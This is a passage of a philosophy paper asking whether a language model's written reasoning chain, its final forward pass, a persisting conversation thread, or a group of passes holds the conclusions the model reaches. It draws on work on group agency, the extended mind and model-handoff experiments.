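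Written steps can also help without being good reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite 2025 work by Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues in which models trained on invalid or nonsensical steps sometimes did better than models trained on correct ones. A chain containing such steps can compute the right answer without deriving it in the way its words suggest.

### The thinker that these accounts assume

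Boghossian, Broome, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum disagree about what an inference requires, but they all describe it as happening within one thinker. In Boghossian's definition, a person infers a conclusion from a premise if she judges the conclusion true because she herself takes the premise to support it.

Suppose a card asks where Russ's spouse was born. Someone who knows only whom Russ married writes "Hay" on it and leaves. A stranger who knows only where Hay was born finds the card and writes "Showing" underneath. The card now has a correct answer that depends on both facts. None of these accounts implies that the two people have made an inference together. We would first need a reason to treat the pair as a thinker before applying any of these accounts to it.

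Premise 3 is meant to go the other way, from the derivation to the thinker. The argument works only if "inference" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4. In Boghossian's sense, inferring includes judging the conclusion, so premise 4 is true by definition. But premise 3 then amounts to the claim that the chain has made a judgement merely because it has completed a derivation. If "inference" means only a derivation, premise 3 is easy to accept, but premise 4 is false, as in the case of the student who rejects the axioms. A defender of the argument therefore needs separate evidence that the chain believes something.

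### What belief would add

On dispositional views, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, act and reason as if it were true. On interpretationist views, a system has a belief if ascribing it is part of the best explanation of how the system behaves. Both views tie belief to a pattern of behaviour, so one correct sentence is not enough. A system that believes Russ's spouse was born in Showing should give the same answer when the question is reworded, rely on that belief in later reasoning, and give it up on learning that Russ is not married to Hay.

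Results on stability are mixed. The models that learned about Russ and Hay recalled each fact reliably but could combine the two only in writing. Before it writes anything, such a model is at best in a position to work out the answer, as most people are with 68 plus 57. Once it has written the sentence naming the city, later passes can use it. The supposed belief lasts only as long as that text, because in a new conversation the model has to work out the answer again.

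Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein doubt whether language models have full beliefs, partly because their answers vary with the prompt. They also report Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for finding beliefs inside a network, which says that an internal state should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, be readable by the same method in every subject area, and guide what the model writes. Current methods do not meet this standard. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on the negations of those statements, the probes did worse than chance.

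There is better evidence that later steps use earlier results, since changing an intermediate result can change the answer. But no later step can use a conclusion that comes last in a chain.

Shi's experiments with edited facts come closest to testing revision. After ordinary fine-tuning, models often failed to draw the consequences of a new fact about someone's citizenship, though Shi's training method made such failures much less common.

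Another test is to withdraw a premise after the model has drawn its conclusion. Suppose the user replies to the sentence about Hay by saying that Russ is married to somebody else. The model should no longer say that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, but it should still say that Hay was. Balesni and colleagues scored answers to single questions, so their results do not show how their models would do on this test. Experiments that change a step before the model answers do not show this either, because a conclusion can depend on a premise when the model draws it and still persist after the premise is withdrawn.

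### A wrong answer given at once

Suppose a model gives somebody else's birthplace when it must name the city immediately, but answers "Showing" when it can write out the steps. This looks like the case of Pettit's workers, who vote against the pay sacrifice while their group decides in favour of it. That would make it a contrary-verdict case, and the chain would have a much better claim to a judgement of its own.

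But the two answers come from different chains. No pass in the written chain had to name the city immediately, and its first pass produced the word "The". The wrong answer is evidence of what that first pass would have produced under different instructions, not of what it did in the written chain.

On average, the Llama and Qwen models gave the right city no more probability than a city taken from another question, so the wrong answer may not be a verdict. The software has to pick some token, and the city it picks is closer to Broome's number picked at random than to a judge's finding that there was no breach of contract.

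Other wrong answers are less like guesses. Millière and Buckner cite a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that language models, like people, are biased when what is believable conflicts with what is logically valid. A model that gives the same believable but wrong answer every time has something closer to a view. But this view would count as a member's dissent only if it were present inside the chain that ends with the right answer.

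The probes of Xu and colleagues offer a way to look for it. On multiple-choice questions, the probes' early predictions were less accurate than the models' final answers. Some of the errors may be the probes' own, but some chains may have begun with an inclination towards a wrong answer and ended with a pass that gave the right one. That would be a change of mind, whereas Pettit's workers all still reject the sacrifice when their group accepts it.

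People often change their minds like this. Someone blurts out a wrong total, works through the sum on paper and corrects herself, and nobody concludes that she is a group whose members disagree. Boghossian thinks that a fully rational person has to check the results of her quick thinking in this way.

### Whether there are any beliefs to distribute

A sceptic can object that nothing in the system has beliefs, so the question of which part holds the belief does not arise. Millière and Buckner note that, on demanding accounts of reasoning, language models cannot reason if they have no attitudes.

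Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that what language models write has no meaning, however useful it is to readers, because a speaker's intentions help determine what her words mean and models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Because she meant the animal, most people would say that she has said something false, even if all her listeners took her to mean the equipment.

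If they are right, the sentence about Hay states no premises and no conclusion. Nothing about the model settles whether "Hay" is a person or dried grass. One reply, which Millière and Buckner attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that words in a model's output can refer to things through the people who used those words before. This works for "Yoko Ono", but Hay is an invention, and no history of use leads back to a real person. The invented facts that give the cleanest evidence for premise 1 are therefore the hardest cases for this reply. (People do reason about fictional characters, so a name without a bearer need not prevent an inference.)

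Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the scepticism. They accuse many sceptics of arguing that a language model continues text and is therefore just a system that continues text, which is like arguing that Michael Jordan plays basketball and is therefore just a basketball player. They also warn against treating a model's mistakes as evidence that it has no mind, since children give absurd answers and nobody doubts that children think. Their own case starts from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. Even if this persuades us that there are beliefs, it gives no special support to the view that chains hold them, because people observe ChatGPT answering, not a series of passes answering.

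We can also reply to the sceptic while conceding a great deal. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by David Chalmers to look in language models for "generalized" attitudes, which leave out features peculiar to human belief. Similarly, we can say that a system has a quasi-belief if it behaves as a believer would, whether or not it means or feels anything. A sceptic can accept that models have quasi-beliefs, and we can still ask whether a chain can have one that none of its passes has.

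The reply leaves the question open, but the definition needs another condition. A spreadsheet cell gives the same total whenever anyone looks, other cells use that total, and it changes when someone corrects an entry. If that were enough for a quasi-belief, the definition would face the laptop problem again. An interpretationist can exclude the cell because its formula explains everything it does, so talk of belief adds nothing. The chain would then also hold a quasi-belief only if talk of belief helped explain what it does.

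Appealing to quasi-beliefs also makes it too easy to show that no pass holds the conclusion. A pass produces one token and ends, so it can't repeat its answer, use it later or take it back. By that standard no pass quasi-believes anything, even what it can work out by itself. Astra's chains would then have quasi-beliefs that their passes lack even on questions that Astra can answer at once, and all the evidence about what a single pass can derive would be irrelevant. If we instead credit a pass with whatever the same network would do given other texts, every pass has the same dispositions, and they belong to the network's weights as much as to any chain.

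## Who would hold the conclusion: the chain, its last pass, or one subject that keeps notes

If the sceptics are wrong, a model that works out in writing where Russ's spouse was born makes an inference and believes the result, that the spouse was born in the city of Showing. The holder of that belief may be the chain, the last pass, which writes the city's name, or a single subject that lasts through all the passes and uses the text as its notes.

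### The pass that writes the answer

The longer version of the answer reads: "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing. So Russ's spouse was born in Showing." Most of the passes that produce it fill in grammar or repeat a name. The table shows the passes that matter to the inference and the one that ends the answer.

| Token the pass gives | What the text already states | What the pass adds |
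|---|---|---|
| first "Hay" | neither fact | whom Russ married, from the weights |
| first "Showing" | Russ is married to Hay | where Hay was born, from the weights |
| second "Showing" | both facts | the step that combines them |
| last full stop | both facts and the conclusion | only the punctuation |

The pass that produces the second "Showing" reads both premises in the text and draws the conclusion in a single hop. It takes the premises from earlier passes, much as a mathematician takes a lemma from a colleague without checking the proof. She herself still believes the theorem she proves with it, even though the full proof includes her colleague's work. So if a pass can hold anything, this one holds the conclusion and lacks only the full derivation.

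In the one-sentence answer that the models of Balesni and colleagues learned, the pass that gives "Showing" may only recall Hay's birthplace. But the next pass, which gives the full stop, has the whole sentence in its text and could accept the conclusion as any reader could. (Whether a pass does anything with a sentence's content when it only has to end the sentence is less clear.)

All this assumes that a pass can combine two premises it reads. Newer models do this reliably in simple cases, but Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. A three-layer transformer that they trained on artificial examples also guessed at first, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. In the answer about Russ, nothing comes between the premises and the conclusion. A chain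 of thousands of words may contain dozens of half-relevant results, and a pass at the end may be less able to pick out the two it needs.

Often a pass at the end has no need to. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, had one model write out its reasoning on a problem and cut the text into ten segments. They then gave a weaker model the problem with the first segment, with the first two, and so on. In one version of the experiment, the weaker model had to answer directly from what it had read. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only when the text already stated the right number. (The figure covers problems that the first model had solved.)

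A pass that writes the final answer after such a text is probably copying it from the text. If so, we should credit the conclusion to the earlier pass that first wrote the number. The experiment doesn't show how much of the computation that pass did, because a tenth of a long text can contain many tokens.

If some pass holds the conclusion, the autonomy thesis has little left to explain. The chain's judgement about Russ's spouse would just be the judgement of the pass that wrote the second "Showing", as in a group that lets one person decide. The earlier passes still affect the outcome. If the text had named someone other than Hay, the answer would have been another city, although the pass that supplied the name had no view about cities. A person's beliefs depend in the same way on what other people tell her, and we don't add a second believer to explain that.

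Sloan holds the purest version of this view, that the model is the forward pass. He answers the objection that models plan ahead by saying that no one can sensibly choose the next token without some idea of what may follow. So on his view, planning a rhyme happens inside each pass and doesn't require a planner that lasts for the whole line. He also advises anyone who wants an honest answer from a model to ask a question it can answer with one token.

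By that rule, the models that learned about Russ and Hay do not know where Russ's spouse was born, since they name the city no better than chance. Sloan can reply that a pass with "Hay" in its text is a different pass, and that this one does know. But then nobody ever works anything out. When a person adds up a column of figures, someone who did not know the total comes to know it, whereas on Sloan's view a pass that could not answer is replaced by one that can.

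### One thinker and a long proof

People cannot keep a long proof in mind all at once either. Descartes, in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, distinguishes intuition, which grasps something clearly and all at once, from deduction, which takes time. He says we can know how the last link of a long chain connects with the first without seeing every link at once, if we have gone through them in order and remember that each joins the next. Deduction, on his account, gets its certainty from memory.

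He imagines learning how a magnitude A relates to B, then how B relates to C, C to D, and D to E. This does not let him see how A relates to E. To see that, he runs through the relations repeatedly, until he passes from the first to the last so quickly that he leaves hardly anything to memory and seems to see the whole at once.

Before he rehearses, Descartes is in much the same position as a model with a five-part question. He can grasp each relation but can't combine them all at once. Yet Descartes is the one who finds the relation between A and E, in several acts of thought. No one credits it to a group of momentary thinkers, one of whom saw how A relates to B and another how B relates to C. This is a serious problem for premise 3. Even when a whole completes a derivation that none of its parts completes, the parts may be successive acts of one thinker, in which case the inference is that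 thinker's own.

The comparison is weaker for rehearsal. Gaukroger's *Descartes' Conception of Inference* reports that the philosopher Ian Hacking takes the passage to mean that deduction has no real role in knowledge, and likens it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's view of proofs as "gas". On that reading, one would go through the steps in order to stop needing them, and a person can get closer to that point by practising. A model that rereads its own steps gains no layers, and its weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, so any lasting change of this kind has to come from training.

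Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, starts from the same remark about long deductions. As *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) summarises his view, memory's only role in a proof is to preserve beliefs, and it adds nothing to their justification. When a mathematician uses the result of step 3 in step 40, her reason for believing it is still the argument she gave at step 3. She does not need an extra premise that her memory is reliable.

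If the text does for a model what memory does for the mathematician, the passes carry out one continuous derivation. The pass that produces the second "Showing" then does not have to judge whether the text above it is trustworthy. Its reason for holding that Russ is married to Hay is the same as the earlier pass's.

But Burge gives the same account of verbal communication, which he thinks can preserve a belief from one person to another. (He later extended this work to computer-aided proofs, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*.) So his account fits one subject who remembers the earlier steps and equally fits a last pass that relies on them as a person relies on a colleague's word. A chain can preserve a justification from its first line to its last whether or not a single thinker lasts that long. We know that the mathematician was the same person at step 3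 and step 40 from facts that have nothing to do with the proof. For a model, we still need something that plays the part of the person.

### The notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and sets off for 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

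They name conditions that make the notebook more than a reference book. Otto always has it with him, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them without checking. They add, with less confidence, that he must have endorsed each entry in the past.

A model's text meets the first two conditions better than a notebook does. Every pass has the whole text available without having to look anything up. Models also tend to rely on what their text says, though they sometimes correct it. The condition about past endorsement is harder to meet. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that anyone can edit, copy or merge the transcript of a conversation and have a different model continue from the result. The transcript also has no handwriting, which might help Otto notice if a stranger had written in his notebook.

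Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa give the standard objection in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). A thing does not become part of someone's thinking just because the thinking depends on it. They call the assumption that it does the coupling-constitution fallacy. On a more ordinary description, Otto believes the address is in his notebook, looks it up, and only then comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street.

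Adams and Aizawa's objection still leaves a thinker in Otto's case, because Otto without his notebook is a man with wishes, habits and a body. A model without its text is a set of weights that thousands of conversations share. The weights may store both facts about Russ and Hay, but in this model they do not yield the conclusion without written steps. If the text is only a tool, no one believes the conclusion from the end of the last pass until another pass reads the text, so the objection favours the pass. Clark and Chalmers's view favours a subject that includes its notes, because if the text is part of the thinker, the belief can last through that gap, as Otto's does while he sleeps.

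We could also think of the written steps as talk. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* quotes a passage from Plato in which Socrates defines thought as the soul's conversation with itself, and opinion as what the soul arrives at when it no longer doubts. Buckner also cites the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children solve problems by talking to themselves and that adults do the same silently. For example, a rhyme about rabbit ears can help a child get the steps of tying a shoelace in the right order.

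Buckner does not conclude that a language model has opinions, because he thinks it lacks too much, including memories that carry over between conversations, lasting goals, and senses. He suggests that it could supply the inner speech of a larger system that has these things. An opinion expressed in a chain would then belong to the larger system rather than to the chain, just as an opinion someone mutters belongs to the person. The models that answered questions about Russ were not part of such a system, so on this view their chains did not express any thinker's opinions.

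### The conversation as the subject

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. This entity is tied to the memory thread of one conversation, so it lasts longer than a single pass. Benjamin Congdon explains on his website how Chalmers reaches this view by elimination.

The subject would be the thread, a series of running copies of one model or several, each active for one step of the conversation. One copy succeeds another if it receives the conversation so far as its context. The model itself can't be the subject because it is only an abstract set of numbers, which do nothing until a machine runs them. A particular machine can't be the subject because one machine serves many conversations at once and a conversation can move between machines. One model running on a succession of machines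 can't be the subject either, because a company can switch models partway through and the user will still seem to be talking to the same partner.

A thread has an advantage over a chain in holding a conclusion, because it continues after the answer. This brings it closer to Broome's reasoner, who is open to correction. A thread can state that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, rely on that claim ten minutes later, and take it back.

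Congdon objects that threads turn out not to be unified when we look closely. Some models send each token through a different selection of their weights, and a programmer could have two models write alternate tokens of the same answer. Congdon has not tried this, but he strongly expects that the text would still make sense. He concludes that if threads exist at all, each lasts only one token, a view close to Sloan's.

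A defender of threads can accept the example. Under Chalmers's definition, each running copy need only receive the history from the one before, so two models taking turns would form a thread with very short stages. Any thread can be divided until each stage is a single pass. The thread then consists of all the chains in the conversation, with the user's messages between them. The two views therefore involve the same passes, but differ over whether to describe them as members of a group or as stages in the life of one subject.

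The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any such subject exists. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes him as saying that every step in a conversation is a separate event, and that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step and another in Virginia the next. He compares this to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Detailed notes help the new doctor but do not make her the same person as the previous one.

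*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the copies of a model are far more alike than two doctors are. For a fair comparison, the new doctor would need the same brain and the same history of experience as the old one. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whatever causes it, and these doctors would have a good deal of it. This is a fair answer to Birch's claim that no plausible theory of identity could support a lasting subject. But Birch's doctors also illustrate the last-pass view, because a doctor who reads the notes comes to believe the diagnosis herself, whether or not her brain is a copy of her predecessor's.

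Shanahan thinks we don't have to choose. When a model writes "I", the word may refer to the network or to the participant in one conversation, and he sees no hidden fact that makes one of these correct. He also doubts that a pass is limited to an instant, like the consciousness William James compared to "a glow-worm spark", aware only of the point it lights up. A pass takes in the conversation so far, and its task is to predict what comes next, so nothing in its design confines it to a single word. If Shanahan is right, people can say that the pass or the thread drew the conclusion, depending on what they want to explain. The argument for chain-level attitudes would then fail too, because it claims to establish who holds the conclusion.

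### The chain as a group

The group reading is most plausible when the parts of a chain differ. In the other half of their experiment, Cheng and colleagues let the second model continue reasoning from the unfinished text. On the competition problems, 88% of its first correct answers now came before the text had stated the right number. On logic puzzles whose solutions have many parts, the second model had seen an average of 38% of the parts when it first got the whole solution right, compared with 83% when it had to answer directly. Because one network did part of the work and another finished it, it sounds natural to say that the two of them solved the problem.

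The group reading also makes sense of errors that are no particular pass's fault. Suppose a pass gives "Hay" a probability of 0.9 and another name, "Ann", a probability of 0.05, and the random draw lands on "Ann". Later passes reason correctly from the statement that Russ is married to Ann and name the wrong city. Each pass has done its part properly, as each of Pettit's workers does. The failure lies in the way the system combines their contributions. (A single thinker can also make a slip of the pen and copy it from line to line, so the example does not rule out one subject with notes.)

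The first of the four tests from the arguments about groups is whether the members lack the attitude. The answer about Russ fails this test if passes can hold attitudes, because the pass that gives the second "Showing" holds the conclusion. If passes can't hold attitudes, the chain meets the test as easily as a brain does, since neurons have no beliefs either. A longer answer may meet the test even if passes can hold attitudes. Suppose a model works out how a list of swaps rearranges a thousand cups, and writes the final order one cup at a time. Each pass supplies only one cup. The pass that ends the answer has the complete list in its text, but it can tell that the list is complete without taking in the order, so the chain may have reached a conclusion that no pass ever held.

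The next test is whether the organisation of the group, and not chance, fixes the attitude. Written answers about Russ and Hay do well, because they follow a procedure that the models had learned. The draw that lands on "Ann" does badly, because only chance made the text state something to which the pass gave a low probability, even though the result looks like a group overruling its member. Chains that work backwards from a hint also fail, since the answer was fixed before the steps were written.

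The third test requires a conclusion to guide later reasoning or action. Intermediate results do this, and in long tasks they may do it for hours. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studies what happens when a second model takes over halfway from a coding agent, a model that works on a program over many steps. When a cheaper model took over from a stronger one, the quality of the work fell if the cheaper model received the edited files without the record of how the stronger model had produced them. So the record contained something useful that the edits did not. The conclusion of a short chain has no such use before the chain ends, and any later use belongs to the thread.

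A thread can fail this test as well. Buckner observes that a language model will often swing between incompatible positions if someone keeps telling it that it is wrong. He is mainly describing older systems such as GPT-3 and allows that newer ones may be steadier.

On present evidence, the chain does not meet the fourth and last test, which is whether ascribing the attitude explains something that the members' states do not. Saying "The chain has concluded that Russ's spouse was born in Showing" has some explanatory value, because it covers many wordings at once, such as "Hay, whom Russ married, comes from Showing", and lets us predict that later passes will treat them alike. But we can predict the same thing by saying that the text means Russ's spouse was born in Showing and that later passes read it. Ludwig's account, on which several contributors produce a result and no further agent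 exists, explains the case just as well. The same is true of the thousand cups, where the finished list explains whatever anyone later does with it.

Threads face the same objection. Chalmers can avoid it because a thread may have a quasi-belief even if the text and the weights already explain everything the thread does. A chain could have quasi-beliefs in the same way, but they would then not be evidence of a group mind.

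### Handing the steps to someone else

The readings disagree most clearly about what happens when a chain changes hands.

| Who holds the conclusion | A different model finishes the steps | The same model resumes on another machine |
|---|---|---|
| The last pass | the pass that states the conclusion, whichever model it belongs to | no difference |
| One subject, which is the network | a new subject takes over someone else's notes | the same subject |
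| One subject, which is the thread | the same subject, if it receives the history | the same subject |
| The group | a group with different members | the same group |

Interrupting a chain does not help to decide which of these candidates holds the conclusion. Shanahan points out that the computer can stop after any token, do other work for any length of time and then continue without changing the text. Commercial systems routinely do something similar. According to Sloan, Google's interface for Gemini gives the user's software an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the software has to send back with every request. Otto would be in a similar position if he gave his notebook to a visitor after each conversation and could not continue until the visitor returned it.

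Changing the model does affect accuracy. The weaker models in Cheng and colleagues' study came close to a stronger model's accuracy when given its complete reasoning, with an average gap of 0.17 percentage points on competition problems, 0.46 on academic questions and 3.63 on logic puzzles. They did much worse on their own. For example, SmolLM3-3B solved 40% of the competition problems, while Qwen3-4B, one of the models whose reasoning it received, solved 70%.

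*Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports larger losses when the second model has to finish the reasoning. Gemma-3-1B, continuing solutions begun by the larger Gemma-3-4B, got 42% of mathematics problems right when it received the first quarter of the text and 55% when it received the first three quarters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 44% to 64%. Neither was as accurate as one model writing the whole solution.

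We would expect a smaller model to finish a solution less well than a larger one, whichever model started it. So this loss need not mean that the steps belonged to someone else, as a believer in one subject might argue. *The Handoff Tax* found that the direction of the change matters. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, passing on less of the earlier record improved the balance of cost and quality. Whether inherited steps help seems to depend on how good they are and how well the new model can use them.

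Using such experiments to find the owner of a conclusion faces a deeper difficulty. If two models wrote the same steps, one model's next pass would do the same thing with either copy, because it works only from its weights and the text. The model's later behaviour therefore couldn't show which model had written the steps. Anyone who thinks the conclusion belongs to one subject that keeps notes has to say that ownership depends on the text's history, as it does with Otto's notebook, and that a perfect forgery would fool the model as it would fool Otto.

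Behaviour could still provide indirect evidence. An experimenter could put the same mistaken step in either the model's own earlier reply or the user's message, then supply evidence against it. If the model defended the step more firmly, or corrected it more readily, when it appeared in its own reply, that would give the thread some of the unity we expect of one thinker. If it treated both alike, its relation to its own notes would be no closer than its relation to a stranger's, and the last-pass view would be the simpler one.

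Supporting the group reading would take different evidence, namely a chain that resembles Pettit's workers. An experimenter could stop a chain after every sentence, including the last step, demand an immediate answer each time, and look for a case where all of these answers contradict the conclusion that the chain finally states. The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that such cases will be rare. Models that had read the complete reasoning and had to answer directly did almost as well as the model that wrote it, so an answer given right after the finished steps seems nearly always to match them.
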